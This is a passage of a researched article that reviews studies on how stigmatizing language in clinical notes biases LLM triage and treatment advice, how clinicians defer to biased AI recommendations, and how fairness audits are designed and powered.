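*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stigmatizing language: doubt about what the patient reports, blame for not following treatment, and descriptions that malign the patient. One of the paper's invented patients is a man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. He takes hydroxyurea to prevent the attacks.

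| Kind | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | "unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" |
| Maligning | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "about 8–10 pain crises per year" |

Some of these phrases also leave out facts. In the neutral note, the man uses a wheelchair and missed his refill because he now lives three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note includes the three blocks, but not as the reason he missed the refill. It also omits that he visits the emergency department (ED) so often because of his pain crises.

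*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (2026) points out that once a clinician enters a stigmatizing term, colleagues can copy it into later notes, where several more people will read it. The term can affect how they treat the patient. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which trainee doctors treated a patient's pain less aggressively after reading a biased description. An LLM reads the same words but can't examine the patient to check them.

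In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) accept that some patients misremember or lie, and they don't object to notes that record this. But they would replace "poor historian", a stock phrase for someone who gives an unclear account, with a description of the actual problem, such as "patient is uncertain of some details".

### Patients who later got worse

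UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* study in which the emergency physician Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested how such details affect triage. The researchers used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source LLMs which patient was more likely to get worse and should go first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models chose the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who had deteriorated and asked again.

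Comparing pairs of patients whose outcomes are known lets researchers tell whether a changed answer is a mistake. Suppose two women arrive with similar symptoms and vital signs, and one of them needs intensive care six hours later. A model ranks that woman first, but when her summary also describes her as a frequent visitor, it ranks the other woman first. The sicker woman's condition is the same in both versions, so the new ranking is wrong and the label caused the error. Without knowing the outcomes, the researchers couldn't have told whether the label made the model's ranking worse or better.

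Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of added detail. Calling the patient a frequent visitor turned the model away from the right choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent visitor label did some harm with every model at both hospitals.

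These are the highest rates, and the results varied a lot between models. If a model chose correctly in 700 of 1,000 pairs without the label, a rate of 9.4% would mean that adding the label turned it away from the right patient in 94 pairs, leaving as few as 606 correct. The net loss could be smaller, because Alexander does not report how often the label turned a model towards the right patient.

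Stigmatizing wording did more damage than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Alexander describes the two versions as different phrasings of the same idea, but the published examples also differ in their facts. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today has different medical risks from one in stable treatment, so a doctor might reasonably treat them differently. Another pair contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". The visit count is a fact rather than an insult, and only the neutral version gives the model a medical reason for concern. The differences of 1.4 to 7.1 points therefore reflect both tone and content.

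Frequent visitors may also be less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally sick. Suppose 100 pairs of patients each include one frequent visitor, and the other patient gets worse in 60 of them. A model that always ranked the frequent visitor second would be right 60 times, which is better than guessing. But in all 40 of its mistakes, the frequent visitor would be the one who got worse. Jarrett and colleagues put the label on the patient who got worse, so their test measures the harm to patients like those 40 but can't show whether the label would make the model more or less accurate across all patients.

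Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. This suggests the models did not regularly move sick Black patients down the queue. The result is consistent with the earlier experiments in which models rated Black patients as more urgent, because in this design a label that raised the urgency of the patient who later got worse would look harmless or even helpful. The same increase in urgency would show up as harm only if the label were on the other patient.

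Jarrett's test also involved choosing between two patients, while a triage nurse has to rank a full waiting room. The researchers recommend that hospitals test any triage model against past patients' outcomes before using it.

### The same patient in two kinds of words

Huang and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, which gave them more control over the wording. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four patients with conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that laboratory tests can't confirm). Each neutral note had versions with 1 to 21 stigmatizing phrases. They also varied details such as the patient's name, age, sex and race, which gave 1,920 prompts per model for each condition.

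The models chose among four treatment plans. For the patient with obesity and knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering an MRI scan or referring him to a surgeon scored 50, and doing both scored 100. If a model chose both for every neutral version but only the scan for half of the stigmatizing versions and both for the rest, it would average 100 on the neutral versions and 75 on the stigmatizing ones.

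Stigmatizing language lowered the scores of all nine models. One sentence of it was enough to change the scores significantly, and they fell further as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment, followed by blame and maligning language. The patient with fibromyalgia lost the most care and the patient with sickle cell disease the least. The effect was largest in Qwen and DeepSeek and smallest in GLM. Huang and colleagues rank these effects in their text but show their sizes only in charts.

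The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire for measuring clinicians' attitudes, with questions such as how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. The answers became more negative in every model and every condition, even where the treatment barely changed. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' representation of the patient had deteriorated. A questionnaire can't establish that, but a model that gives such answers might also write a colder message to the patient.

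Changing the patient's demographic details affected the models much less than changing the language. The comparison is a little uneven, because a stigmatizing note could differ from the neutral one in 21 places. Still, an auditor who changed only race or sex in these notes would have found little wrong with the models.

The results have two main weaknesses. First, Huang and colleagues used only one story per condition, in 128 versions that differed only in details such as name and age, so fibromyalgia may have come out worst because of that particular story or the treatments on offer. Second, the scoring assumes that more care is better. In the sickle cell case, the highest score goes to the largest dose of a strong opioid, for a man who is asleep but easy to wake and isn't keeping his oxygen mask on. A cautious doctor might choose a smaller dose whichever note she had read. Jarrett's study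 doesn't depend on this assumption, because it uses what happened to the patients, so the two studies make a stronger case together than either does alone.

The wording of referral letters can have a similar effect. In *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) ran more than 200,000 queries on five LLMs, using 30 invented referrals to rheumatologists. When the referring clinician's note included a dismissive remark, the models tended to rate the case as less urgent. When the text described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to a psychological cause in 13.1% of cases, compared with 4.5% at baseline.

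Omar and colleagues had expected demographic details to matter most, but race, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect. Mahmud Omar also led the Mount Sinai tests in which demographic labels did change models' advice on emergency cases, so the conflicting results can't simply reflect different teams' expectations. The two studies did differ in their models, medical specialty and questions.

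### Whose notes contain these words

Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend on what researchers count. Beach and colleagues looked for words that explicitly attack a patient's credibility, such as "claims", "malingering" or "poor historian", and found them in fewer than 1% of notes. In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024), Lee, Aysola and colleagues also counted "reports" and "denies", because these words let a doctor record a statement without endorsing it. By that definition, 71% of hospital admission notes expressed doubt. Many doctors write "denies chest pain" out of habit, so most of those notes probably don't show disbelief. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (2025) found stigmatizing language in the notes of 49.3% of 18,646 patients who gave birth.

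In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched medical records from New York's public hospitals for hostile descriptions such as "combative", "belligerent" and "unpleasant". The table compares four of the studies.

| Study | Notes searched | Result by patient group |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million, from five hospitals and associated clinics | 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% about White patients undermined their credibility |
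| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 hospital admission notes | The odds of doubt language were 21% higher for Black than for White patients |
| Gogia and colleagues | 15.0 million, from New York's public hospitals | 15.9% of homeless patients had a hostile term in their notes, compared with 3.1% of all patients |
| Wesevich and colleagues | 39,871, from the University of Chicago | 15% of notes about sickle cell patients had a negative descriptor, compared with 3% for non-Black patients without sickle cell disease, chronic pain or opioid use disorder |

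In Beach's data, the odds of language undermining credibility were 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, after adjustment for other characteristics, including substance use and mental illness. The odds were 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. The racial difference was larger for phrases like "poor historian" than for words implying dishonesty. But clinicians were less likely to write "drug-seeking" or "narcotic-seeking" about Black patients than about others. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors avoid those terms because they recognise the racial stereotype. If so, doctors can change how they write once they notice the problem.

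The racial pattern was different in the New York data, where 4.7% of White patients had a hostile term in their record, compared with 4.1% of Black and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. Homelessness and addiction were much more strongly associated with such terms than race was. Among patients with a drug or alcohol use disorder, 15.3% had one in their record. Some of these patients may have been combative when they arrived, and the search could not separate fair descriptions from unfair ones.

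In Chicago, sickle cell patients' notes had negative descriptors about as often as those of people with opioid use disorder (15% and 14%), although only about a third of the sickle cell patients had opioid use disorder. The rate was 7% for Black patients without sickle cell disease. Nearly all the sickle cell patients were Black, so a negative attitude towards the disease or its treatment would affect Black patients almost exclusively. The most common descriptor was "refuse". Staff may need to know about a refusal, but a doctor can record it as "declined" or give the patient's reason.

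### From words to unequal care

No study has traced the full path from stigmatizing words in patients' notes, through a triage model, to unequal care. Beach, Gogia and the others counted words but did not run a triage model on the notes. Jarrett and colleagues ran models on real patients' records but added the details themselves. The claim that these words produce unequal care between groups is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

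As a rough calculation, suppose that any stigmatizing term in a record leads a model to underestimate the urgency of 5% of the patients who have one. At the New York rates, this would affect about 8 in every 1,000 homeless patients, but fewer than 2 in every 1,000 patients overall. At the rates in Beach's data, a model that read one note per patient would underestimate the urgency of about 5 in every 10,000 Black patients and 4 in every 10,000 White patients, so the racial gap from explicit words of disbelief would be tiny. The gap could be much wider among sickle cell patients, or if models also react to subtler phrases. A model that read more notes per patient would also be more likely to encounter a stigmatizing term. In New York, only 0.6% of notes had a hostile term, but 3.1% of patients had at least one such note.

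Stigmatizing words may also counteract the effect of a label such as "homeless". In earlier tests, stating that a patient was homeless usually made models rate the case as more urgent. A real homeless patient's record may also contain the word "noncompliant", and the combined effect is unknown. A frequent-visitor label could be harder to avoid than a hostile adjective, because software can count past visits even if no doctor comments on them.

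### Removing the words

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, each on the model that had reacted most strongly in a given condition. Letting the model reason at length before it answered reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The benefit shrank when the note contained many stigmatizing phrases, and nearly disappeared in the cirrhosis case. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

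The researchers conclude that models have difficulty recognising stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Missing information may be another reason. The rewriting instructions rightly prohibited adding facts, so a model given "no-showed for his last appointment" could say more politely that the man didn't come, but could not restore the neutral note's explanation that he had trouble getting there.

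A model trained for the task can recognise stigmatizing language well. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026) reports 97.2% accuracy on intensive-care notes for an LLM with extra training, and 97.9% at a second health system. But if such language were as rare as in Beach's data (0.82% of notes), and the model were 97.2% accurate both on notes that contain it and on notes that don't, only about 22% of its flags would be correct. Unless someone checked the flags, software that rewrote flagged notes would change many that had nothing wrong with them.

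In a pilot programme, New York's public hospitals are replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in frequently used note templates and screening forms. Changing a template affects every note that staff later write with it, but it can't stop a doctor from typing "claims" in the free text, so the hospitals are also training staff.

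## How clinicians act on a biased recommendation

With most of the tools described so far, a nurse or doctor makes the final decision, so a biased output harms a patient only if it changes what the clinician does. Researchers have measured deference (accepting advice without checking it) in several trials. They have less evidence on anchoring (staying close to the first suggestion) and selective acceptance (following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype). Hardly anyone has measured what happens when a patient's place in the queue determines the outcome before staff review the case, or when past decisions are reused as training labels.

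### Police or medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how biased advice affects decisions. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers instructed participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

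The researchers randomly described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and either made clear that he was Muslim or did not mention religion. One group of participants decided without advice. The other four groups saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat all the men alike. Some participants saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw only whether the model had flagged a risk of violence.

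The table shows the clinicians' results as odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The last column compares the odds of calling the police when the model's output favoured doing so with the odds when it did not.

| Advice | African-American vs Caucasian | Muslim vs religion not mentioned | Model pointed to police vs did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
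| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Without advice, clinicians showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54, so if clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, they would call for about 40% of African-American men. Participants without clinical expertise responded similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical expertise did not clearly protect against biased advice.

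Biased flags produced no significant gap, and the last column suggests this is because clinicians ignored them. Adam and colleagues think the biased model may have pointed to the police so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. But when staff ignore a flag, it also can't help the patients it correctly identifies. Clinicians did follow the unbiased flags to some extent, while the other participants did not significantly follow either kind.

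The evidence that flags are safer is also weaker for race than it first appears. The intervals for the racial gap under biased recommendations and under biased flags overlap heavily, and a rough comparison of the two estimates suggests the difference could be due to chance. The difference in how far clinicians followed the model, 2.82 against 0.87, is much too large to be due to chance.

Stating race and religion outright may have made participants more guarded. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed a bias that the written labels did not. The experiment also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its model gave only one line of advice, whereas a current LLM can add a fluent paragraph of reasons.

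### Wrong advice from an LLM

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

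In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians offered sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference after adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors on only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Every physician had access to advice, so part of the difference may come from losing good help on those cases rather than from being misled.

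Doctors also let errors through when an LLM drafts their messages to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed drafted replies to 18 portal messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

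Studies of medical images vary widely in how much they find wrong AI suggestions affect clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

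Deference looks much rarer in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. The experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but the resulting estimates were less accurate under it. This matters in emergency departments, where nurses often have little time.

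These percentages depend partly on what the researchers divide by. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI advice, which was wrong in 120. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong advice in 93 of those, but in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the software. In the other 12, the pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the wrong advice. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings, but pathologists had been right alone in at most 39 of the 120, so they gave up a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of the readings where they had one and the advice was wrong. Over the whole trial, the software corrected 477 diagnoses, and accuracy fell in 32 readings.

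A single rate of deference for all clinicians would therefore mean little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. None of these studies compares patient groups, but they show that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice, so a group that receives more wrong advice will probably suffer more errors as a result.

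### Whether explanations help

One proposed safeguard is to show clinicians an explanation of each AI prediction so that they can spot faulty reasoning. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study. Clinicians used chest X-rays and other information to judge whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them, including three with systematically biased predictions.

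Clinicians alone were right 73% of the time. Unbiased predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an explanation, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Biased predictions lowered accuracy, and explanations did not significantly help, Healthcare Dive reports. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A systematic bias is also hard to recognise from one patient, because the reasons given for that patient can look sensible.

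LLMs can produce explanations in ordinary language, which may be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

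The format also affected how often radiologists repeated the model's mistakes. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the model's top diagnosis in 80.0% of assessments, compared with 30.6% for a diagnosis alone and 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning. Listing alternatives seems to have made the first diagnosis more convincing, although it might have been expected to make doctors consider more possibilities.

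The three figures come from different sets of cases, though, because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format. It got five of the 20 diagnoses wrong when it gave only an answer, seven when it ranked a list and four when it reasoned step by step. The list group's mistakes may have been on cases that radiologists would have got wrong anyway. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. But that analysis dropped the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

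### Who answers first

A hospital could reduce anchoring by asking doctors to decide before the software shows its answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared this order with the reverse in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, who worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The model answered first in one arm and gave a second opinion after the physicians had answered in the other.

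Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Those in the second group had scored 75% before they saw the answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The model alone scored higher than the physicians alone, so staying close to its answer would be expected to raise their scores. Doing so would cause harm where the model is worse than the physician, and a biased classifier may be worse for only one group of patients. Even in this trial, seeing the model's answer second lowered the physician's score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

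The model also anchored on the physician's view, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of cases where it had the physician's answers, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. If a doctor underestimates an illness because of who the patient is, a second opinion from the model could therefore repeat her mistake.

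### Selective acceptance

Even advice that is fair on average could lead to unequal decisions if staff accept it selectively. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, describes this selectivity as adopting algorithmic advice when it matches existing stereotypes. A triage nurse might accept "not urgent" for a homeless patient but question the same label for a well-dressed one.

The police experiment gives some evidence against this. The unbiased model recommended calling the police equally often for each group of men. If clinicians had accepted that recommendation more readily for African-American men, a racial gap should have appeared, but the odds ratio was 0.72. The written labels may again have made clinicians careful.

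Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, looked for the same problem in triage. They showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with a suspected heart problem. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors reading the same script. Only 12% initially chose the correct answer, aspirin and referral to the emergency department, and 26% would have had the patient come back in a week. The physicians then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers to this and three other questions.

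The physicians' scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 percentage points for each. The advice did not depend on race or sex, so the trial shows that physicians accepted similar help for both patients, but not what they would have done with biased advice. It used a single story and had 25 physicians per patient, so it could also have missed a moderate difference. Because the patients differed in both race and sex, opposite effects of the two could have cancelled out.

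### When the queue makes the decision

All these experiments gave participants a case and asked them to judge it. A classifier that sorts an inbox also affects how soon a clinician sees each case. Suppose 80 messages are waiting and a nurse reads 12 an hour. If the software puts a message describing a stroke in 60th place, she reaches it after almost five hours. She may disagree with the ranking as soon as she reads the message, but it has already delayed the patient's treatment.

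At Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, clinicians read the most serious messages much sooner with software that sorts them by urgency, but a message wrongly sorted as routine might wait longer than before. A trial in which every participant reads every case can't detect this delay, and average waiting times can hide it. Manual sorting also creates queues, so a fair test would compare how long seriously ill patients in each group wait with the software and with manual sorting. Reading a random sample of messages from the bottom of the queue early would reduce these delays and show how many urgent messages were there.

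### What a second reader can catch

How much a biased tool harms patients depends heavily on whether staff check the cases it does not flag. In a hypothetical hospital, a tool misses 32% of ill patients in Group A and 17% in Group B, the same rates as in the opioid screening audit. Staff working alone miss 20% in both groups. A patient gets care if either the tool or a staff member flags them.

If staff review every patient independently, an ill patient goes without care only when both the classifier and the staff miss the illness. This happens to 0.32 × 0.20 = 6.4% of ill patients in Group A and 0.17 × 0.20 = 3.4% in Group B. If staff defer completely to the classifier, the miss rates stay at 32% and 17%.

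| How staff use the tool | Group A missed | Group B missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Full deference | 32% | 17% | 15 |
| Deference for half the patients | 19.2% | 10.2% | 9 |
| Independent review | 6.4% | 3.4% | 3 |
| Review, but staff miss half of the patients the tool misses | 16% | 8.5% | 7.5 |

If staff always defer to the tool, Group A is worse off than it was without software and Group B is slightly better off, which creates a gap that did not exist when staff worked alone. Independent review helps both groups and narrows the gap to 3 points, although an ill patient in Group A is still almost twice as likely to be missed. Group A is worse off than with no tool once staff defer for more than about 53% of patients, while Group B benefits at any level of deference. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore keep a tool that harms Group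 A.

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. Independence means that staff are no worse than usual at spotting the patients the tool misses, but cases that are difficult for the tool are often difficult for staff too. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of those where the software was wrong. A nurse and a classifier reading the same brief note also lack the same information, though the nurse could learn more by asking the patient a question.

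Acting when either the tool or the staff flags a patient also produces more false flags. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, independently of the other, together they wrongly flag 9.75%. When the flag is for opioid misuse, the extra false flags can themselves do harm.

### Decisions that become training labels

Staff decisions go into the record, and a later classifier may learn any bias in them, just as it may learn bias from how staff sort portal messages. Deferring to the tool also hides its errors. Suppose the hypothetical hospital records the illness only in patients whom the tool or the staff flagged. With independent review, the records contain about 94 of every 100 ill patients in Group A, and the tool flagged 68 of those 94. Its false negative rate appears to be 27% in Group A and 14% in Group B. Both figures are too low, but the gap is still visible. With full deference,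 the records contain only patients whom the tool flagged, so its false negative rate appears to be zero in both groups. A new classifier that matched those records perfectly would still miss 32% of ill patients in Group A and 17% in Group B.

Staff may not notice that a classifier's labels are wrong, even after seeing how patients respond to treatment. DHInsights describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified invented patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, and recommended more doses for those it called highly sensitive. The treatment worked about equally well in both groups. Physicians who had seen these results still judged that following the AI had been mostly correct.

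A trial with real patients found less sign of AI content entering the record. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's help to notes written by physicians who didn't. A classifier trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans recorded. They take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result doesn't rule out that physicians accepted suggestions close to what they would have written anyway.

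None of the studies described here follows the whole feedback loop, which would mean comparing a classifier before and after a hospital retrained it on decisions the classifier had influenced, using reference labels from outside that loop. A hospital could at least store the nurse's first judgement separately from the tool's suggestion and the final triage level, and train only on cases with an independent outcome.

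### AI-supported triage in practice

Despite these risks, a tool that staff use alongside their own judgement can improve triage. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, R. Andrew Taylor, an emergency physician at Yale, and colleagues evaluated a tool that shows the triage nurse a recommendation. Nurses who had it were better at identifying which patients would need surgery, intensive care or another hospital stay. The tool is not an LLM, as JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* explains.

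*AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a Becker's Hospital Review announcement for a talk by the researchers, reports that time to initial care fell by 33% and time to care for critically ill patients fell by 17.3%. It also reports that the tool improved detection of severe illness most for marginalized groups. These gains followed a rollout across several sites, so other changes in the departments may have contributed.

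Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, examined equity in the same programme. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients. That would mean recognising 77 more Black patients and 24 more White patients per 1,000 severely ill patients in each group. The effect on equity depends on where each group started. These gains would have closed the gap if sensitivity had been 60% for Black patients and 65% for White patients, but would have opened one in favour of Black patients if the groups had started level.

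This is encouraging, but the figures by race come from a summary on a commercial website, which is weak support for such an important claim. Three of the study's seven authors, including the two who led the data analysis, are also affiliated with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, which makes the tool. An independent evaluation at another hospital system would be more convincing, particularly if it recorded how often nurses overrode the tool for patients in each group and whether the nurse or the tool was right.

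## What the audits can and cannot detect

Researchers used counterfactual or outcome-based tests to find most of the inequalities described so far. Each method misses faults that the other can detect. Roy and colleagues point out that when an audit finds no gap, the result doesn't show whether there is none, the group was too small to reveal one, or the auditors examined the wrong features.

### Changing a detail or comparing outcomes

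A counterfactual test changes one detail in a text, such as the word "female", and keeps the rest the same. If the answer changes more often than it does when the model is run twice on the same text, the detail is responsible. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer or what later happens to the patient. But keeping the rest of the text the same also removes the differences between real patients' records, such as how much the doctor wrote, the words the doctor chose and how ill the patients were when they arrived.

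In an outcome-based test, researchers run the tool on real records, which preserve the differences between patient groups, and count how many ill patients it missed in each group. To do this, they have to know who was ill. The count shows which group is worse off, but not whether the cause is a label, thinner notes or a harder mix of cases.

A classifier that checks only for the word "heroin" would pass a counterfactual test on race, because changing "Black" to "White" in a note never changes its output. It would still fail an outcome-based test if Black patients' notes mentioned heroin less often, which is one possible reason the opioid screener missed more of them.

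The opposite can also happen. In the EQUITRIAGE audit, one model was biased against women despite good calibration. A tool can also have equal error rates and still be biased in this way. Suppose women's notes are slightly more detailed than men's, so that a tool would catch 85 of 100 ill women and 80 of 100 ill men if it ignored sex. But the tool lowers the score of anyone described as female, so it misses five more of the women. Its false negative rate is then 20% for both sexes, and the outcome-based test finds no gap, even though five ill women go without care because their notes describe them as female.

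| Fault | Counterfactual test of the group label | Outcome-based test |
|---|---|---|
| The tool lowers the score when the text says "female" | Detects it | Detects it only if women end up with a higher error rate |
| The tool works poorly on short notes, and one group's notes are short | Misses it | Detects it, given enough cases |
| Doctors underdiagnose one group, and the tool has learned from their records | Detects it only if the tool uses the label itself | Misses it if those doctors' diagnoses are the reference labels |
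| The tool's answers are partly random | Can mistake it for bias, unless researchers also repeat identical texts | Detects it only as lower accuracy |

Researchers can also combine the methods, as Jarrett and colleagues did when they added details to the records of patients whose outcomes they knew. A hospital could do the same with the records of its own past emergencies.

Finding the cause of a gap is harder than detecting the gap. Roy and colleagues tested their audit method, KAISEN, on simulated patients, so they knew the true cause of every gap. One part of the method replaces the disadvantaged group's values for suspected proxies with those of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. KAISEN identified the cause in all 144 test cases when it was given the right list of proxies. When given the wrong list, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap,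 and it gave no warning of the error. A hospital has no list of the true proxies, and in free text almost any phrase could be one.

### How many cases an audit needs

Only patients who have the condition count towards a false negative rate, so an audit of thousands of records may measure that rate on a few dozen people. Auditors can calculate in advance how many such patients they need. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a gap if none exists.

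For true false negative rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of true cases needed in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With the opioid audit's rates of 0.32 and 0.17, this gives (1.192 + 0.503)² / 0.0225, or about 128 cases. If the higher rate were 0.22, the gap would be a third as large and the audit would need nearly eight times as many cases.

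| False negative rates | True cases needed per group | Patients needed per group if 1.1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 32% and 17% | About 128 | About 11,600 |
| 22% and 17% | About 980 | About 89,000 |

Manual screening at Rush found a 1.1% rate of opioid misuse. A 5-point gap in sensitivity matters to patients because it means 50 more missed cases per 1,000 ill people, but few hospitals could detect it on their own.

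Auditors can also calculate the smallest gap they could reliably detect with the data they have. Roy and colleagues did this for 15 patient characteristics, such as race, income and housing, across 16 simulated diseases. They measured each gap as the difference between groups in either the share of true cases caught or the false positive rate, whichever difference was larger. Their formula for the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of true cases in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30.

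| Characteristic | Average gap (points) | True cases in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
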